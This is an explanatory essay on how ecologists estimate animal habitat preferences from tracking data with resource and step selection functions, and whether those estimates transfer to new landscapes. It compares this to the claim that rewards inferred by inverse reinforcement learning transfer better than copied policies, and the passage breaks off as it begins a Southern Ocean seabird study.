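# Do preferences inferred from animal movement transfer to new environments?

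## What do ecologists infer from an animal's track, and what is claimed for inferred rewards?

Habitat selection analysis uses records of where animals go to estimate which features of a landscape they favour or avoid. Most of these records now come from collars and tags that log positions by radio, GPS or satellite, sometimes every few minutes. Ecologists match the positions to maps of features such as vegetation, slope, snow and roads, fit a statistical model, and use it to explain the animals' behaviour or predict where they will be. Gerber, Setash and colleagues (2025), in *A plain language review and guidance for modeling animal habitat-selection*, list population management and land protection among the uses of these predictions. Several countries also have laws under which governments designate "critical habitat" for threatened species.

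Ecologists often need to predict how animals will use a place where nobody has tracked them, or a familiar place that a road or a warmer climate has changed. They have therefore long had to ask whether a preference estimated in one landscape holds in another. Machine-learning researchers have a similar question about artificial agents. Some infer a goal from observed behaviour, hoping that the goal will carry over to new surroundings better than a copy of the behaviour would. Data from tracked animals can test that hope outside the laboratory, provided that the preferences ecologists estimate are close enough to goals.

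### From a track to a preference estimate

Suppose a deer's collar logs 1,000 locations over a summer, 600 in forest and 400 in meadow. *Use* is the share of an animal's recorded locations, or of its time, that falls in a habitat, so this deer's use of forest is 60%. That figure alone doesn't indicate that the deer likes forest, because if forest covered 90% of the ground, a deer wandering at random would spend more time there than this one does.

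The missing quantity is *availability*, which is how much of each habitat the animal could have used, as the analyst defines it. Suppose forest covers 30% of the deer's home range and meadow covers 70%. Dividing each habitat's share of use by its share of the range gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for forest and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for meadow. The ratio for forest is 3.5 times the ratio for meadow, so the deer is found 3.5 times as often in a hectare of forest as in a hectare of meadow.

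A *resource selection function* (RSF) puts this comparison into a formula that can handle many features at once. Its usual form is

w(x) = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ),

where the x's are measured features of a place and the β's are *selection coefficients*. A selection coefficient expresses how much more or less the animal uses a feature than its availability would predict. Positive means more, negative means less, and zero means use in proportion to availability. For the deer there is one feature, coded 1 for forest and 0 for meadow. Meadow gets w = exp(0) = 1, forest has to get 3.5, and so β = ln 3.5, or about 1.25.

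*Relative Selection Strength* (Avgar, Lele and colleagues, 2017) recommends interpreting the size of a coefficient by comparing two places that differ in one feature and match in all the others. If the coefficient for distance from a road were 0.2 per kilometre, animals would use a place exp(0.2 × 5), or about 2.7, times as much as an otherwise identical place 5 km closer to the road.

Ecologists don't agree on what to call w, the ratio of use to availability. *Generalized Functional Responses for Species Distributions* (Matthiopoulos, Hebblewhite and colleagues, 2011) calls it the animal's preference. *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat‐selection modeling* (Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues, 2021) reserves "preference" for selection when all habitats are equally available. Preference in this second sense is hard to observe in the field, because real landscapes almost never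 offer their habitats in equal amounts.

To estimate an RSF, the analyst codes each of the deer's locations as 1 and random points across its home range as 0, then fits a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The deer may well have stood at one of those random points between two collar readings, so an RSF yields only relative use (this hectare against that one), not the probability that the deer visits a given hectare. There must be enough random points to describe the landscape, and Gerber and colleagues advise adding more until the coefficients stop changing, starting at 10 per recorded location and going up to at least 100. In *Open habitats and species differences shape space use* (2026), a study of semi-feral cattle and horses at Danish rewilding sites, the researchers drew 20 random points per recorded location and checked that the estimates were stable. They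 used open grassland as the reference habitat, so each coefficient compared another habitat with grassland.

Analysts estimate availability by assumption, whereas a collar measures use directly. They draw a boundary, often the smallest convex polygon that contains all the recorded locations, and treat everything inside it as equally available to the animal. If the deer's ecologist had drawn a wider boundary that included more meadow, so that forest made up only 15% of the area, the same 1,000 locations would have given a ratio of 8.5 instead of 3.5 and a coefficient of 2.1 instead of 1.25.

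### One step at a time

The assumption that the whole home range is available to the animal fails badly when the collar reports often. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, an animal with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and a reading every 15 minutes can cover at most 1,350 metres between readings. It cannot reach a wood 6 km away in that time. An RSF that counts the wood as available at every reading will attribute the animal's absence to dislike when the actual cause is distance.

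A *step selection function* (SSF) deals with this by comparing each observed step, the straight line between two successive locations, with other steps the animal could have taken from the same point. Analysts generate these control steps at random, usually from the lengths and turning angles in the recorded tracks. In *Female Wild Turkeys Exhibit Context Dependence in Their Selection of Roads* (2026), for instance, each location a bird used stands against 10 alternatives. The model then treats the track as a long series of choices. Florko, Togunov and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations*, write the probability of a step i as

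exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ),

where the sum runs over the observed step and its controls, and η adds up the coefficients times the features of each step.

Suppose the deer steps from a forest edge into the forest, and of three control steps, one ends in forest and two end in meadow. Using the deer's earlier coefficient of 1.25 for illustration, a forest endpoint has weight 3.5 and a meadow endpoint has weight 1. The model gives the step the deer took a probability of 3.5/(3.5 + 3.5 + 1 + 1), or 39%. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make all the steps in the track, taken together, as probable as possible.

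Many current SSFs estimate movement and habitat selection jointly. They multiply w by a *movement kernel*, which describes how the animal would move if it had no habitat preferences, and they can account for ground conditions that affect its pace, such as deep snow that shortens its steps. An SSF thus defines what habitat is available anew at every location, while an RSF defines it once for the whole home range or study area.

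### Mapping a place where nobody tracked an animal

To predict use, the analyst reverses the first calculation, multiplying each habitat's availability by its w and then dividing by the total so that the shares add up to one. In the home environment, this returns the observed use. Forest gets 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05 and meadow gets 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, so forest's share is 1.05/1.75 = 60%.

In a second valley with 10% forest and 90% meadow, forest gets 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 and meadow gets 0.9, so the model predicts that deer will spend 0.35/1.25, or 28%, of their time in forest. To map a real valley, the analyst divides it into small cells, computes w from each cell's features, and colours the cells from low to high. An SSF takes more work because it predicts only the next step. The analyst can still colour the cells by w, but estimating long-run use requires more, such as simulating many steps through the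 new valley and counting where the simulated deer ends up.

This calculation combines availability in the second valley with w from the first, so the analyst is assuming that w stays the same when the environment changes. *Transferability* is how well a model fitted in one place or period predicts another.

### Two scores for a predicted map

Checking such a map requires tracks from animals in the new place and a way to compare scattered points with a graded surface. The usual scores for yes-or-no predictions fit poorly because the random points are not true absences. Boyce, Vernier and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluating resource selection functions*, proposed an alternative that became common. Their method sorts the map's cells into classes, from lowest predicted use to highest. Each class's share of the animal locations is divided by its share of the area, so a value of 1 is what chance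 would give. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the classes and these adjusted frequencies, which depends only on their order. It is 1 if the frequencies rise from each class to the next, −1 if they fall each time, and near 0 if there is no trend.

Here is a made-up example with five classes and 100 locations.

| Predicted use | Share of area | Share of locations | Locations ÷ area |
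|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Low | 20% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Middle | 20% | 14% | 0.7 |
| High | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Highest | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |

The low and middle classes are the wrong way round and everything else is in order, which gives a correlation of 0.9.

The model may be excellent, but the score shows only how well it ranks habitats. Frequencies of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 would give a perfect score of 1, even though the map hardly separates good ground from bad. A model can also score high and still get the *amount* of use wrong. If the deer model predicted 28% of time in forest and the true figure was 50%, its ranking of forest above meadow would still be correct.

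It also matters which locations the analyst holds back. Boyce and colleagues illustrated the method with 1,072 radio locations from 92 grizzly bears in the Greater Yellowstone region. For each season they split the data into five parts, fitted the model to four and tested it on the fifth, rotating which part was held back. This guards against a model that merely memorises its data. But the test locations come from the same landscape as the data used to fit the model, so a good score on them is no evidence of transfer. A test of transfer needs locations from another place or time.

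The second score refines the first. Hirzel, Le Lay and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating the ability of habitat suitability models to predict species presences*, found that the first score depended on how many classes the analyst chose and where the boundaries fell. Their Continuous Boyce Index replaces fixed classes with a window that slides along the scale of predicted suitability, from 0 to 1. The first window might cover 0 to 0.1, the next would start slightly higher, and the last would cover 0.9 to 1. For each window, the analyst divides its share of animal locations by its share of the map. The index is the rank correlation between this ratio and suitability.

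Suppose the bottom window covers 20% of the map and holds 5% of the locations, for a ratio of 0.25. A middle window covers 10% and holds 10%, for a ratio of 1, and the top window covers 2% and holds 8%, for a ratio of 4. If the ratio rises steadily from the bottom window to the top, the index is 1. An index near 0 means that the map does no better than chance. A negative index means that it does worse than chance, because the animals gather where the model predicted few of them. Like the older score, the index measures only order, not the size of the differences.

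### Rewards, policies and the claim

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a cyclist who rides from home to a railway station every morning, it gives the probability of each turn at each junction. A *reward* is a function that scores situations or actions, and the usual assumption is that the agent tries to maximise its total over time. The cyclist's reward might be 50 points for reaching the station, minus 1 for each minute on the road and another 3 for each minute in heavy traffic.

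An engineer who has recorded a month of these rides can use them in two ways. *Behaviour cloning* fits a policy directly to the record, learning that the cyclist turns left at one junction and goes straight on at another, without inferring a reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The engineer looks for point values that would make the recorded rides sensible choices, though usually more than one set of values fits.

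Then the city closes the bridge on the cyclist's route. The copied policy still turns towards the bridge, and it specifies no turn at junctions the cyclist never passed. With the inferred reward, the engineer can compute the best route on a map without the bridge. Working out the best behaviour for a new environment from a given reward is called *re-planning*. It should find a good detour, even though no recorded ride contains one, if the inferred points are right and the new map is accurate.

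In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour and argued that a reward captures a task better than a policy does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes their description of the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The cyclist's reward is clearly succinct, since three numbers replace a list of turns at every junction in the city, but the claim that rewards are transferable needs evidence. Researchers have long used the statement to motivate the field. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) opens with a version of it, then asks when it holds. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) fairly call it a "presupposition".

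IRL research has included animals from the start. Ng and Russell list finding the reward that "a natural system" is optimising as one use of IRL, and the McGill slides give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. A common form of IRL also writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, like the sum inside an RSF's exponential.

Ecologists have also hoped that their models would transfer to new environments, though some have sharply criticized the idea. An RSF uses variables such as forest cover and distance to roads rather than map coordinates, so it seems to describe the animal rather than the place where it lived. Matthiopoulos and colleagues call it a "fallacious assumption" that such a model "will automatically capture the essence of the behavior of the animals" and can therefore be applied to other places and periods. They object that the coefficients depend on how much of each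 habitat was available to the tracked animals. Their generalised functional response (GFR) model addresses this by making the coefficients functions of availability. The online textbook *Modelling Species-Habitat Associations* likewise notes that leaving out coordinates is necessary for transfer but not sufficient.

Both hopes rest on removing incidental detail, whether coordinates or turns at junctions, and trusting that what remains belongs to the agent. But what remains is an estimate from behaviour in particular surroundings, and it may still depend on them. The engineer uses the inferred rewards to re-plan for the new city, whereas an ecologist who maps a new valley with a resource selection function multiplies old coefficients by new availabilities, without working out what a deer that wanted food and safety would do there. So the ecologists' warning does not by itself refute the claim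 about rewards.

### What would count as evidence

The claim is that inferred rewards transfer better than policies. In the cleanest test, researchers would infer a reward from one set of tracks and separately fit a policy that copies the behaviour in them. They would then apply both, without refitting, to a landscape that supplied no data to either, and compare the predictions with the movements of animals tracked there. It would support the claim if planning anew from the reward predicted those movements better than the copied policy did, and by a wider margin than in the original landscape. It would count against the claim if the copied policy did as well or better. Researchers could also estimate the reward independently in both landscapes. The claim would gain support if the estimates matched even though the animals behaved differently, and lose it if the estimates differed, unless there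 were reason to think that the animals' needs differed too.

In machine-learning theory, an inferred reward transfers if the best behaviour under it in the new environment matches the best behaviour under the agent's true reward. Ecologists can't observe a deer's true reward, so they can only judge transfer by where the deer goes. That also depends on other things that might differ between two valleys, such as wolves, hunters, or the habits of the local deer.

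A low score for an RSF in a new place therefore shows only that this model failed to transfer. It counts against inferred rewards only if the coefficients were acting as a reward, the animals in both places wanted the same things, and a copied policy would have done no worse. A high score does not favour either explanation when the second landscape closely resembles the first, because a copied policy should also score well there.

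## Why does an estimated preference change when the landscape changes?

A selection coefficient compares how much an animal uses a habitat with how much of that habitat is available. If a meadow doubles in size and a deer keeps spending the same amount of time in it, the coefficient falls even though the deer's behavior hasn't changed. Animals also change how they spend their time when the habitats around them change, and this affects the coefficient too. An ecologist therefore can't tell from the coefficient alone what caused it to change.

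### One animal, four coefficients

In *The interpretation of habitat preference metrics under use-availability designs*, Beyer, Haydon and colleagues (2010) illustrated the arithmetic with a small example. An animal lives among meadow and forest. Of its 50 recorded locations, 36 are in meadow and 14 are in forest, so it spends 72% of its time in meadow. Let r be the share of the available area that is meadow.

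If the analyst fits an RSF with N random points, about rN of them fall in meadow and (1 − r)N in forest. Logistic regression works with odds, which here means the number of recorded locations per random point. The odds are 36/(rN) in meadow and 14/((1 − r)N) in forest. When the only feature is a yes-or-no one, the fitted coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio between these two odds. N cancels, which leaves

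β = ln[((1 − r)/r) × (meadow locations/forest locations)].

The formula uses the locations only through their ratio, 36/14, or about 2.57. Everything else in it is availability. In the table, the animal's use stays fixed while r varies. The last column shows the result of applying the model fitted where meadow covers 20% of the area to the other landscapes.

| Meadow's share of the area (r) | Actual use of meadow | Fitted β | Use predicted by the model from r = 20% |
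|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 2.33 | 72% |
| 50% | 72% | 0.94 | 91% |
| 72% | 72% | 0 | 96% |
| 90% | 72% | −1.25 | 99% |

Ecologists who fitted their models correctly would report strong selection for meadow in the first landscape and avoidance of it in the last.

The predictions use the same calculation as for the deer's second valley, with a w of 10.3 for meadow and 1 for forest. Where meadow covers 90% of the area, the model predicts that the animal spends 1% of its time in forest, but it actually spends 28%. The error is larger in the other direction. A model fitted where meadow covers 90% of the area predicts 7% use of meadow where it covers 20%.

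Rank-based scores such as the Boyce index would detect only some of these errors. Where meadow covers half the area, the animal's density is higher in meadow than in forest, so the model ranks the two habitats correctly and gets a perfect score even though it overstates meadow use by 19 percentage points. The score would detect the error where meadow covers 90% of the area, because the animal's density is then higher in forest and the model still ranks meadow first.

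### What a constant coefficient requires

The formula can be rearranged as a subtraction:

β = ln(odds of use) − ln(odds of availability),

where the odds of use are meadow locations to forest locations, and the odds of availability are meadow area to forest area. For β to stay the same, the odds of use have to grow by the same factor as the odds of availability. Going from 20% meadow to 90% takes the odds of availability from 1:4 to 9:1, a 36-fold increase. An animal with a constant coefficient would have to increase its odds of being in meadow 36-fold as well.

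Some animals might have the same coefficient in every landscape. One example would be an animal that wanders without a plan, encounters each habitat in proportion to its area, and stays ten times as long on a hectare of meadow as on a hectare of forest. Its coefficient would not change, because its time in meadow would depend only on how much meadow it encountered. An ecologist who applies a resource selection function to a new landscape therefore assumes that the animal behaves this way and has no fixed need for forest.

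### The analyst's boundary

In the table, r changes because the landscape changes. It also changes when an analyst draws a different boundary on the same landscape. For example, when the ecologist studying the deer included more meadow, the coefficient rose from 1.25 to 2.1.

The coefficient can change more with real data. *Holling meets habitat selection* (Dupke, Peters and colleagues, 2021) studied roe deer in Germany's Bavarian Forest National Park, where bark beetles have killed old spruce over about 7,000 hectares. The areas it classes as disturbance areas cover 11.1% of the study area but only 0.8% of the deer's home ranges, and they account for 1.0% of the deer's use. With these figures, and all other land as the alternative, the formula gives a coefficient of −2.5 if the whole study area counts as available and +0.2 if only the home ranges do.

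Both estimates are valid. The deer mostly settle away from disturbed ground, and they use the little that falls within their home ranges roughly in proportion to its area. Ecologists treat the placing of a home range and the choice of habitats inside it as separate levels of selection. Anyone mapping deer in another forest has to know which level a published coefficient describes, because multiplying it by availability measured at the other level will give a badly wrong result.

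Step selection functions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because the length of the control steps depends partly on how often the collar records a location. If it records one every four hours, the control steps reach habitats that are out of range of a 15-minute step.

### Food in one place, cover in another

So far we have assumed that the animal's use of each habitat stays constant. *Functional responses in habitat use* (Mysterud and Ims, 1998) gave a reason why real animals might come close to this. Many need things that no single habitat supplies. Meadow has rich food but no cover, while forest has cover but poorer food. An animal that needs both good food and cover has to split its time between the two habitats, and the split depends on its needs as well as on the area of each habitat.

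Suppose a deer can fill its stomach in eight hours of grazing in meadow and spends the other sixteen under trees, so it is in meadow for a third of the day. If meadow covers 10% of its home range, the coefficient for meadow is 1.5. If meadow covers 60%, the coefficient is −1.1, and the deer appears to avoid meadow even though it gets all its food there. The coefficient changes although the deer's appetite and fear of predators are the same in both ranges.

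Mysterud and Ims called such a pattern a *functional response*, a term Holling had used in 1959 for how a predator's kill rate changes with the density of its prey. In habitat selection, it means that selection for a habitat changes as the availability of habitats changes. The eight-hour deer is an extreme case. If the forest also has some food, a deer with little meadow can get part of its diet from the forest, so its time in meadow will rise less than proportionally as meadow becomes more common.

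A line fitted across many animals can place them between the extremes:

ln(odds of use) = c + s × ln(odds of availability).

A slope s of 1 means that the selection coefficient is the same for every animal, as a standard RSF assumes. A slope of 0 means that use is the same for every animal, as in the example from Beyer and colleagues. Between 0 and 1, use rises with availability while the coefficient falls. Above 1, both rise with availability. *Weather Conditions Drive Dynamic Habitat Selection in a Generalist Predator* (2014), a study of foraging owls, tested slopes of use on availability against 0 and 1. The owls used their two main land covers more evenly than the variation in availability would predict. But weather explained more of the variation in their use of these covers than availability did, so even a well-estimated slope would have left out much of what influenced the owls' habitat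 use.

### What tracked animals do

Red deer in western Norway fit the trade-off argument well. Godvik, Loe and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal scales, trade-offs, and functional responses in red deer habitat selection*, fitted RSFs to tracking data from 62 females whose home ranges held different amounts of pasture. At night, when the deer were feeding, they often used pasture, which has plenty of food and little canopy. By day they rested more and kept mostly to forest. Deer with little pasture selected it more strongly than deer with a lot, but spent less time in it, so the slope is between 0 and 1. The daily rhythm matters as much as the slope because it ties the pattern to feeding and hiding, whereas a falling coefficient could have come from arithmetic alone.

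Dupke and colleagues went further and fitted whole curves. They used 15,267 GPS locations from 36 roe deer, 17 females and 19 males, and classified the land into 11 cover types. For each deer and month they drew a home range and measured the share of each type in it. Regression models then gave the expected use of each type at each level of availability, by hour and month. To these predictions they fitted the three curves that Holling had described for predators, where x is availability:

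- type I, a straight line: use = ax
- type II, which climbs steeply and then flattens: use = ax/(b + x)
- type III, an S-shape that starts slowly: use = ax²/(b² + x²)

In types II and III, a is the ceiling that use approaches, and b is the availability at which use reaches half that ceiling. When b is small, deer use the habitat nearly as much as they ever will even when little of it is available.

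Type II was the most common. The clearest example is males on cultivated meadows at midnight in June, with a = 0.24 and b = 0.01. The curve gives 18% use when meadow makes up 3% of a male's range and 22% when it makes up 10%, so more than tripling the meadow adds four percentage points. However much meadow they have, the males spend no more than about a quarter of the night there. Dupke and colleagues conclude that this is apparently enough to feed them, after which they move to cover.

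On a type II curve, use equals availability at x = a − b, which is 23% here. Below that point, the deer use meadow more than in proportion to its area, and above it they use it less. Expressed as selection coefficients relative to all other land, the same curve gives about 2.0 at 3% availability, 0.9 at 10% and zero at 23%. An RSF fitted in a range with 3% meadow would therefore predict 68% use in a range with 23% meadow, three times the 23% given by the curve.

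At noon the curve for the same meadows never rises above 2%, and the males use them less than their area would predict at every level of availability, although the meadows and the share of the range they cover are the same as at midnight. The curve for the old mixed forest, which has more cover and less food, has a slope of 0.94 at noon, close to the straight line assumed in a standard RSF.

Dupke and colleagues hope that a and b will measure a habitat's attraction independently of its availability, making study areas easier to compare. That would be valuable, but the evidence comes from one park. They acknowledge that their two-step method makes the uncertainty in the curves hard to calculate. They also chose among the curve types by closeness of fit alone, which tends to favour types II and III because they have two adjustable numbers and type I has only one. A good fit is also weak evidence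 for a particular mechanism. As they point out, the type II formula also describes the speed of enzyme reactions, so it can't by itself establish that deer are trading food against cover.

In *Functional responses in polar bear habitat selection* (2003), Mauritzen, Derocher and colleagues compared female polar bears from two populations, one living on sea ice in fjords and the other on drifting ice far from land. The best hunting is thought to be in open ice near the edge, but moving there takes more energy and a bear risks drifting away from the main pack. Denser ice serves as a retreat. The bears' use of ice changed with its availability, but the response varied with the season and between the populations. A correction for availability based on the fjord bears therefore could not have been applied unchanged to the drift-ice bears. Mauritzen and colleagues suggest that where bears gather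 may reflect how they divide their time between hunting and retreat, not only where the seals are.

### When the response runs the other way

Moose in central Norway selected good habitat more as it became more common, the opposite of what the trade-off argument would suggest. In *Habitat quality influences population distribution, individual space use and functional responses*, Bjørneraas, Herfindal and colleagues (2011) followed 108 moose over three summers with GPS collars, using one location every two hours. For each moose, they estimated the probability that it was in each habitat and divided that by the habitat's share of the animal's home range.

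Selection for the preferred habitats, which offered food and cover, rose with their availability, so the slope of the line above was greater than 1 for these habitats. Unproductive habitats showed no such relationship. The researchers had expected selection for preferred habitats to be strongest where those habitats were scarce, as earlier studies of hoofed animals had found.

Constant use can't explain this result, because it always makes selection fall as availability rises. One possible explanation is that moose with plenty of woodland offering both food and cover don't need to leave it. Bjørneraas and colleagues expected food and cover to matter, because few large predators live in the area but people hunt moose heavily. The result makes it harder to correct coefficients with a general rule. An ecologist who had seen selection weaken with abundance in red deer, and adjusted a moose model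 to match, would have made the model's predictions worse.

Reindeer on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago, have no predators to hide from. *Functional response in habitat selection and the tradeoffs between foraging niche components* (Hansen et al., 2009) used satellite measurements of plant productivity to compare radiocollared females in two neighbouring populations in summer. Brøggerhalvøya was overgrazed and had fewer plants than Sarsøyra. The two herds were closely related, because reindeer that left Brøggerhalvøya when its population crashed had founded the Sarsøyra herd.

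At Brøggerhalvøya, most reindeer selected productive ground, both when choosing a home range and when moving within it. At Sarsøyra, moisture and other physical conditions mattered more, and the reindeer used patches with less plant matter than reindeer used on average at Brøggerhalvøya, the poorer site. A constant preference for plant matter would not predict this drop in absolute use. Hansen and colleagues think the Sarsøyra reindeer were trading quantity for quality, since drier ground may carry better food. If so, both herds sought nutrition, but biomass was a good guide to it only where plants were scarce.

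With only two sites, though, any other difference between them could be responsible, and there is some evidence that one was. In winter, some females from Brøggerhalvøya walked to Sarsøyra and kept selecting productive ground, much as the reindeer that stayed behind did, while Sarsøyra's residents selected places with sparse plants, good lichen and easier snow. The two groups kept to different parts of the area, so they may not have faced exactly the same choices. Still, the visitors did not adopt the residents' pattern of selection at the richer site, and their past experience is a likely reason.

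Studies that compare individuals have the same difficulty. Where each red deer lived may have depended on its rank, its age or where its mother raised it, and any of these could also influence how it used a meadow. Roe deer in France have used similar mixes of habitat differently, and crowding can also alter selection. The pattern across animals is consistent with a response to availability, but to isolate that response, researchers would need to change the habitats around the same animals and observe what they did.

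### Use or selection?

Ecologists disagree over which of these patterns count as a functional response. Under the definition that Mysterud and Ims introduced, the animal with 36 meadow locations has a strong functional response because its use of meadow is not proportional to availability, even though it spends the same share of its time in meadow everywhere.

Holbrook, Olson and colleagues (2019), in *Functional responses in habitat selection*, reviewed the methods in use and argued that they test different hypotheses, although ecologists tend to treat the results as interchangeable. Some methods test whether *use* changes with availability, and others whether *selection* does. Suppose a type of forest expands from 10% to 20% of the animals' home ranges, and their use of it rises from 20% to 30%. Use still exceeds availability by ten percentage points, but the ratio of use to availability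 has dropped from 2 to 1.5. A researcher can therefore report a stronger response, no change or a weaker response from the same tracks, depending on whether they measure use, the difference between use and availability, or the ratio.

*Effects of large‐scale disturbance on animal space use* (2023) studied sage-grouse, a ground-nesting bird, after an enormous wildfire. It warns that a functional response in selection can be an artefact of changed availability. Fire removes habitat quickly, so if the birds keep using the remaining sagebrush as much as before, their selection coefficient for it will jump. A researcher looking only at the coefficient might then report that the fire had changed the birds' behaviour.

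The term "artefact" is accurate for the birds' time budget but slightly too dismissive of their behaviour. A grouse that spends as much time in sagebrush after half of it has burned must be staying longer in what is left or travelling further to reach it. Keeping use constant can therefore take effort, which an SSF fitted to the same track might detect. The dispute hardly matters to an ecologist who only needs a map of a new place, because an RSF with a fixed coefficient will predict the wrong amount of use unless the animal changed its habits in exactly the proportion that the model requires.

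The distinction matters more for land management. Holbrook, Squires and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and predicting habitat for wildlife conservation*, found that Canada lynx used the youngest stage of regrowing forest less as its availability rose, up to a maximum of 25% of the area. Foresters who want the older regrowth that lynx favour have to start with that young stage. An RSF with one coefficient for young forest would predict that lynx use it more as it spreads, so it would be a poor guide to how much young forest to create at once.

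### False trends in the fitted coefficients

Even when researchers agree on what to measure, the usual method can distort the result. It fits a coefficient for each animal and plots the coefficients against availability. In a 2019 review, Holbrook and colleagues used simulated data and tracks from lynx and woodland caribou to identify two weaknesses in this method.

One weakness is that coefficients are unreliable for animals that have very little of a habitat. A deer whose range is 1% meadow, and which uses meadow in proportion, should be there in about one of 100 locations. If by chance three of the locations are in meadow, its coefficient rises from 0 to 1.1. In a range that is half meadow, two extra locations would raise the coefficient by only 0.08. The unreliable values at the scarce end of the plot can therefore tilt a trend line. Deer with no meadow locations have no finite coefficient.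 If the analyst drops them, every remaining deer at the 1% end has a coefficient of zero or more, so selection will appear strongest where meadow is rare, which is also what the trade-off argument predicts.

The other weakness is the model's *intercept*, the baseline to which the coefficient is added. In the example with 36 meadow and 14 forest locations, the baseline is the log odds for forest, ln[14/((1 − r)N)], which also depends on r. If the analyst gives each animal its own baseline, the coefficient falls by 3.58 between a landscape with 20% meadow and one with 90%. If the analyst gives all animals the same baseline, the meadow coefficient has to account for part of the difference in baselines, and it falls by only 1.50. Many studies use *random intercepts*, which give each animal its own baseline but pull it towards the average, so their estimates fall between these two. The same tracks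 can therefore yield a steep functional response or a much shallower one, depending on how the analyst treats the baseline.

The case for functional responses still holds despite these problems, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on coefficients. The red deer spent less time in pasture when they had less of it, and the Svalbard reindeer used sparser patches at the richer site. But the problems do make the exact shape of a response uncertain, and an ecologist needs that shape to correct a prediction. The generalised functional response models of Matthiopoulos and colleagues have to estimate it from the tracks.

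## How well have models fitted to tracked animals predicted new places?

A model with fixed selection coefficients should mispredict use wherever the mix of habitats changes. Measuring how often real maps fail for this reason, and how badly, requires tracking data from a second place, which few ecologists have. The tests so far have given very mixed results. The same kind of model has ranked land almost perfectly in one new place and worse than chance in another, sometimes for the same species in the same state.

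### Simulated grizzlies in three ecosystems

Four grizzly bear populations remain in the contiguous United States. Conservation planners want to know which land bears might use between these populations, and in two recovery areas that have no resident bears to track. In *Grizzly bear movement models predict habitat use for nearby populations*, Sells, Costello and colleagues (2023) tested whether models of bears in Montana's Northern Continental Divide Ecosystem could predict habitat use by the other three populations, in the Selkirk, Cabinet-Yaak and Greater Yellowstone ecosystems.

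The 65 step selection functions, one for each of 46 females and 19 males, were fitted to locations three hours apart. They used features that an analyst can measure anywhere in the region: early-summer vegetation greenness, ruggedness of the ground, forest edge, riverside habitat, buildings, and distance to land well away from roads.

To map long-run use, the researchers simulated the bears' movements. They placed a simulated bear at a random point in the new ecosystem and drew 11 possible steps from the real bear's recorded step lengths and turning angles. The simulated bear took one of these steps at random, with each step's probability equal to its score divided by the total for all 11. They ran each of the 65 models 100 times, for 5,000 steps per run (equivalent to three active seasons), making 32.5 million steps per ecosystem. They then counted the visits to each 300-metre cell and sorted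 the land into ten classes of equal area, with separate maps for males and females.

The researchers checked the maps against GPS locations from bears living in the three ecosystems. They report 651,827 locations in total, although their figures for the separate populations add up to 633,198. More than four-fifths came from Greater Yellowstone. The Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak areas overlap and had fewer collared bears, so the researchers combined them.

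| Bears tested | Rank correlation | Share of locations in the top tenth of the land | Share in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak males | 1.0 | 14.1% | 58.2% |
| Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak females | 1.0 | 24.6% | 75.0% |
| Yellowstone males | 1.0 | 28.8% | 76.3% |
| Yellowstone females | 0.96 | 25.3% | 72.4% |

The correlations look very strong, and the maps were good for three of the four groups. Yellowstone males were nearly three times as common in the top class as they would have been if spread evenly. The females' maps did almost as well in landscapes that had contributed no data to the models.

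### A perfect score for a weak map

For the Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak males, the top tenth of the land held 14.1% of their locations, compared with about 10% for a tenth chosen at random. Protecting the top half of the map would have covered 58% of their locations, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet the correlation was 1.0, the same as for the Yellowstone males and higher than for the Yellowstone females, whose map was far more useful.

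The rank score ignores the size of the differences between classes, and large samples make this weakness worse. With about 50,000 locations from these males, even small differences can produce a stable order, so a perfect score may mean only that the researchers had enough data to detect a slight tendency. The score for the Yellowstone females was 0.04 lower because some classes were out of order, by the equivalent of three swaps between neighbouring classes. It would have dropped less if the classes had been in the right order but the best land had hardly differed from the worst.

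An overall score can also be high when a model fails for part of the year. Sells and colleagues split the locations by season and found correlations above 0.89 for Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak males in every season except summer, when the correlation was −0.41. These males tended to be slightly more common in July and August on land that the map rated lower. The overall correlation could still be 1.0 because it combines all the active seasons, and the upward trend in spring and autumn outweighed the downward one in summer. For females in the same area, the correlation stayed above 0.79 in every season.

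The test's leniency also limits what we can conclude from the males' correlation of −0.41. It does not measure how much they avoided the top classes, and they may have been spread almost evenly over the map. The researchers also suspect that greenness was a poor stand-in for food in summer, the main berry season.

The correlation for Yellowstone females also fell to 0.38 in 2019–2021, after exceeding 0.99 in earlier periods. Predictions were poor for some watersheds, mostly small ones at the edges of the study areas with few collared bears. Sells and colleagues conclude that their models transfer well across the region, which is fair for broad maps of female habitat and for Yellowstone, but the models seem only marginally useful for males in the Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak.

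### Twenty-four kinds of model in the Southern Ocean

A single success or failure might be due to the statistical method. Wilson, Trathan and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and spatial transferability in telemetry-based dynamic species distribution models*, tried 24 methods on the same tracks from ten species of seabirds and marine mammals, including penguins, albatrosses, fur seals and humpback whales. The models related each animal's locations to up to 11 features of the sea, such as depth, temperature, salinity and ice cover, most of them measured daily.

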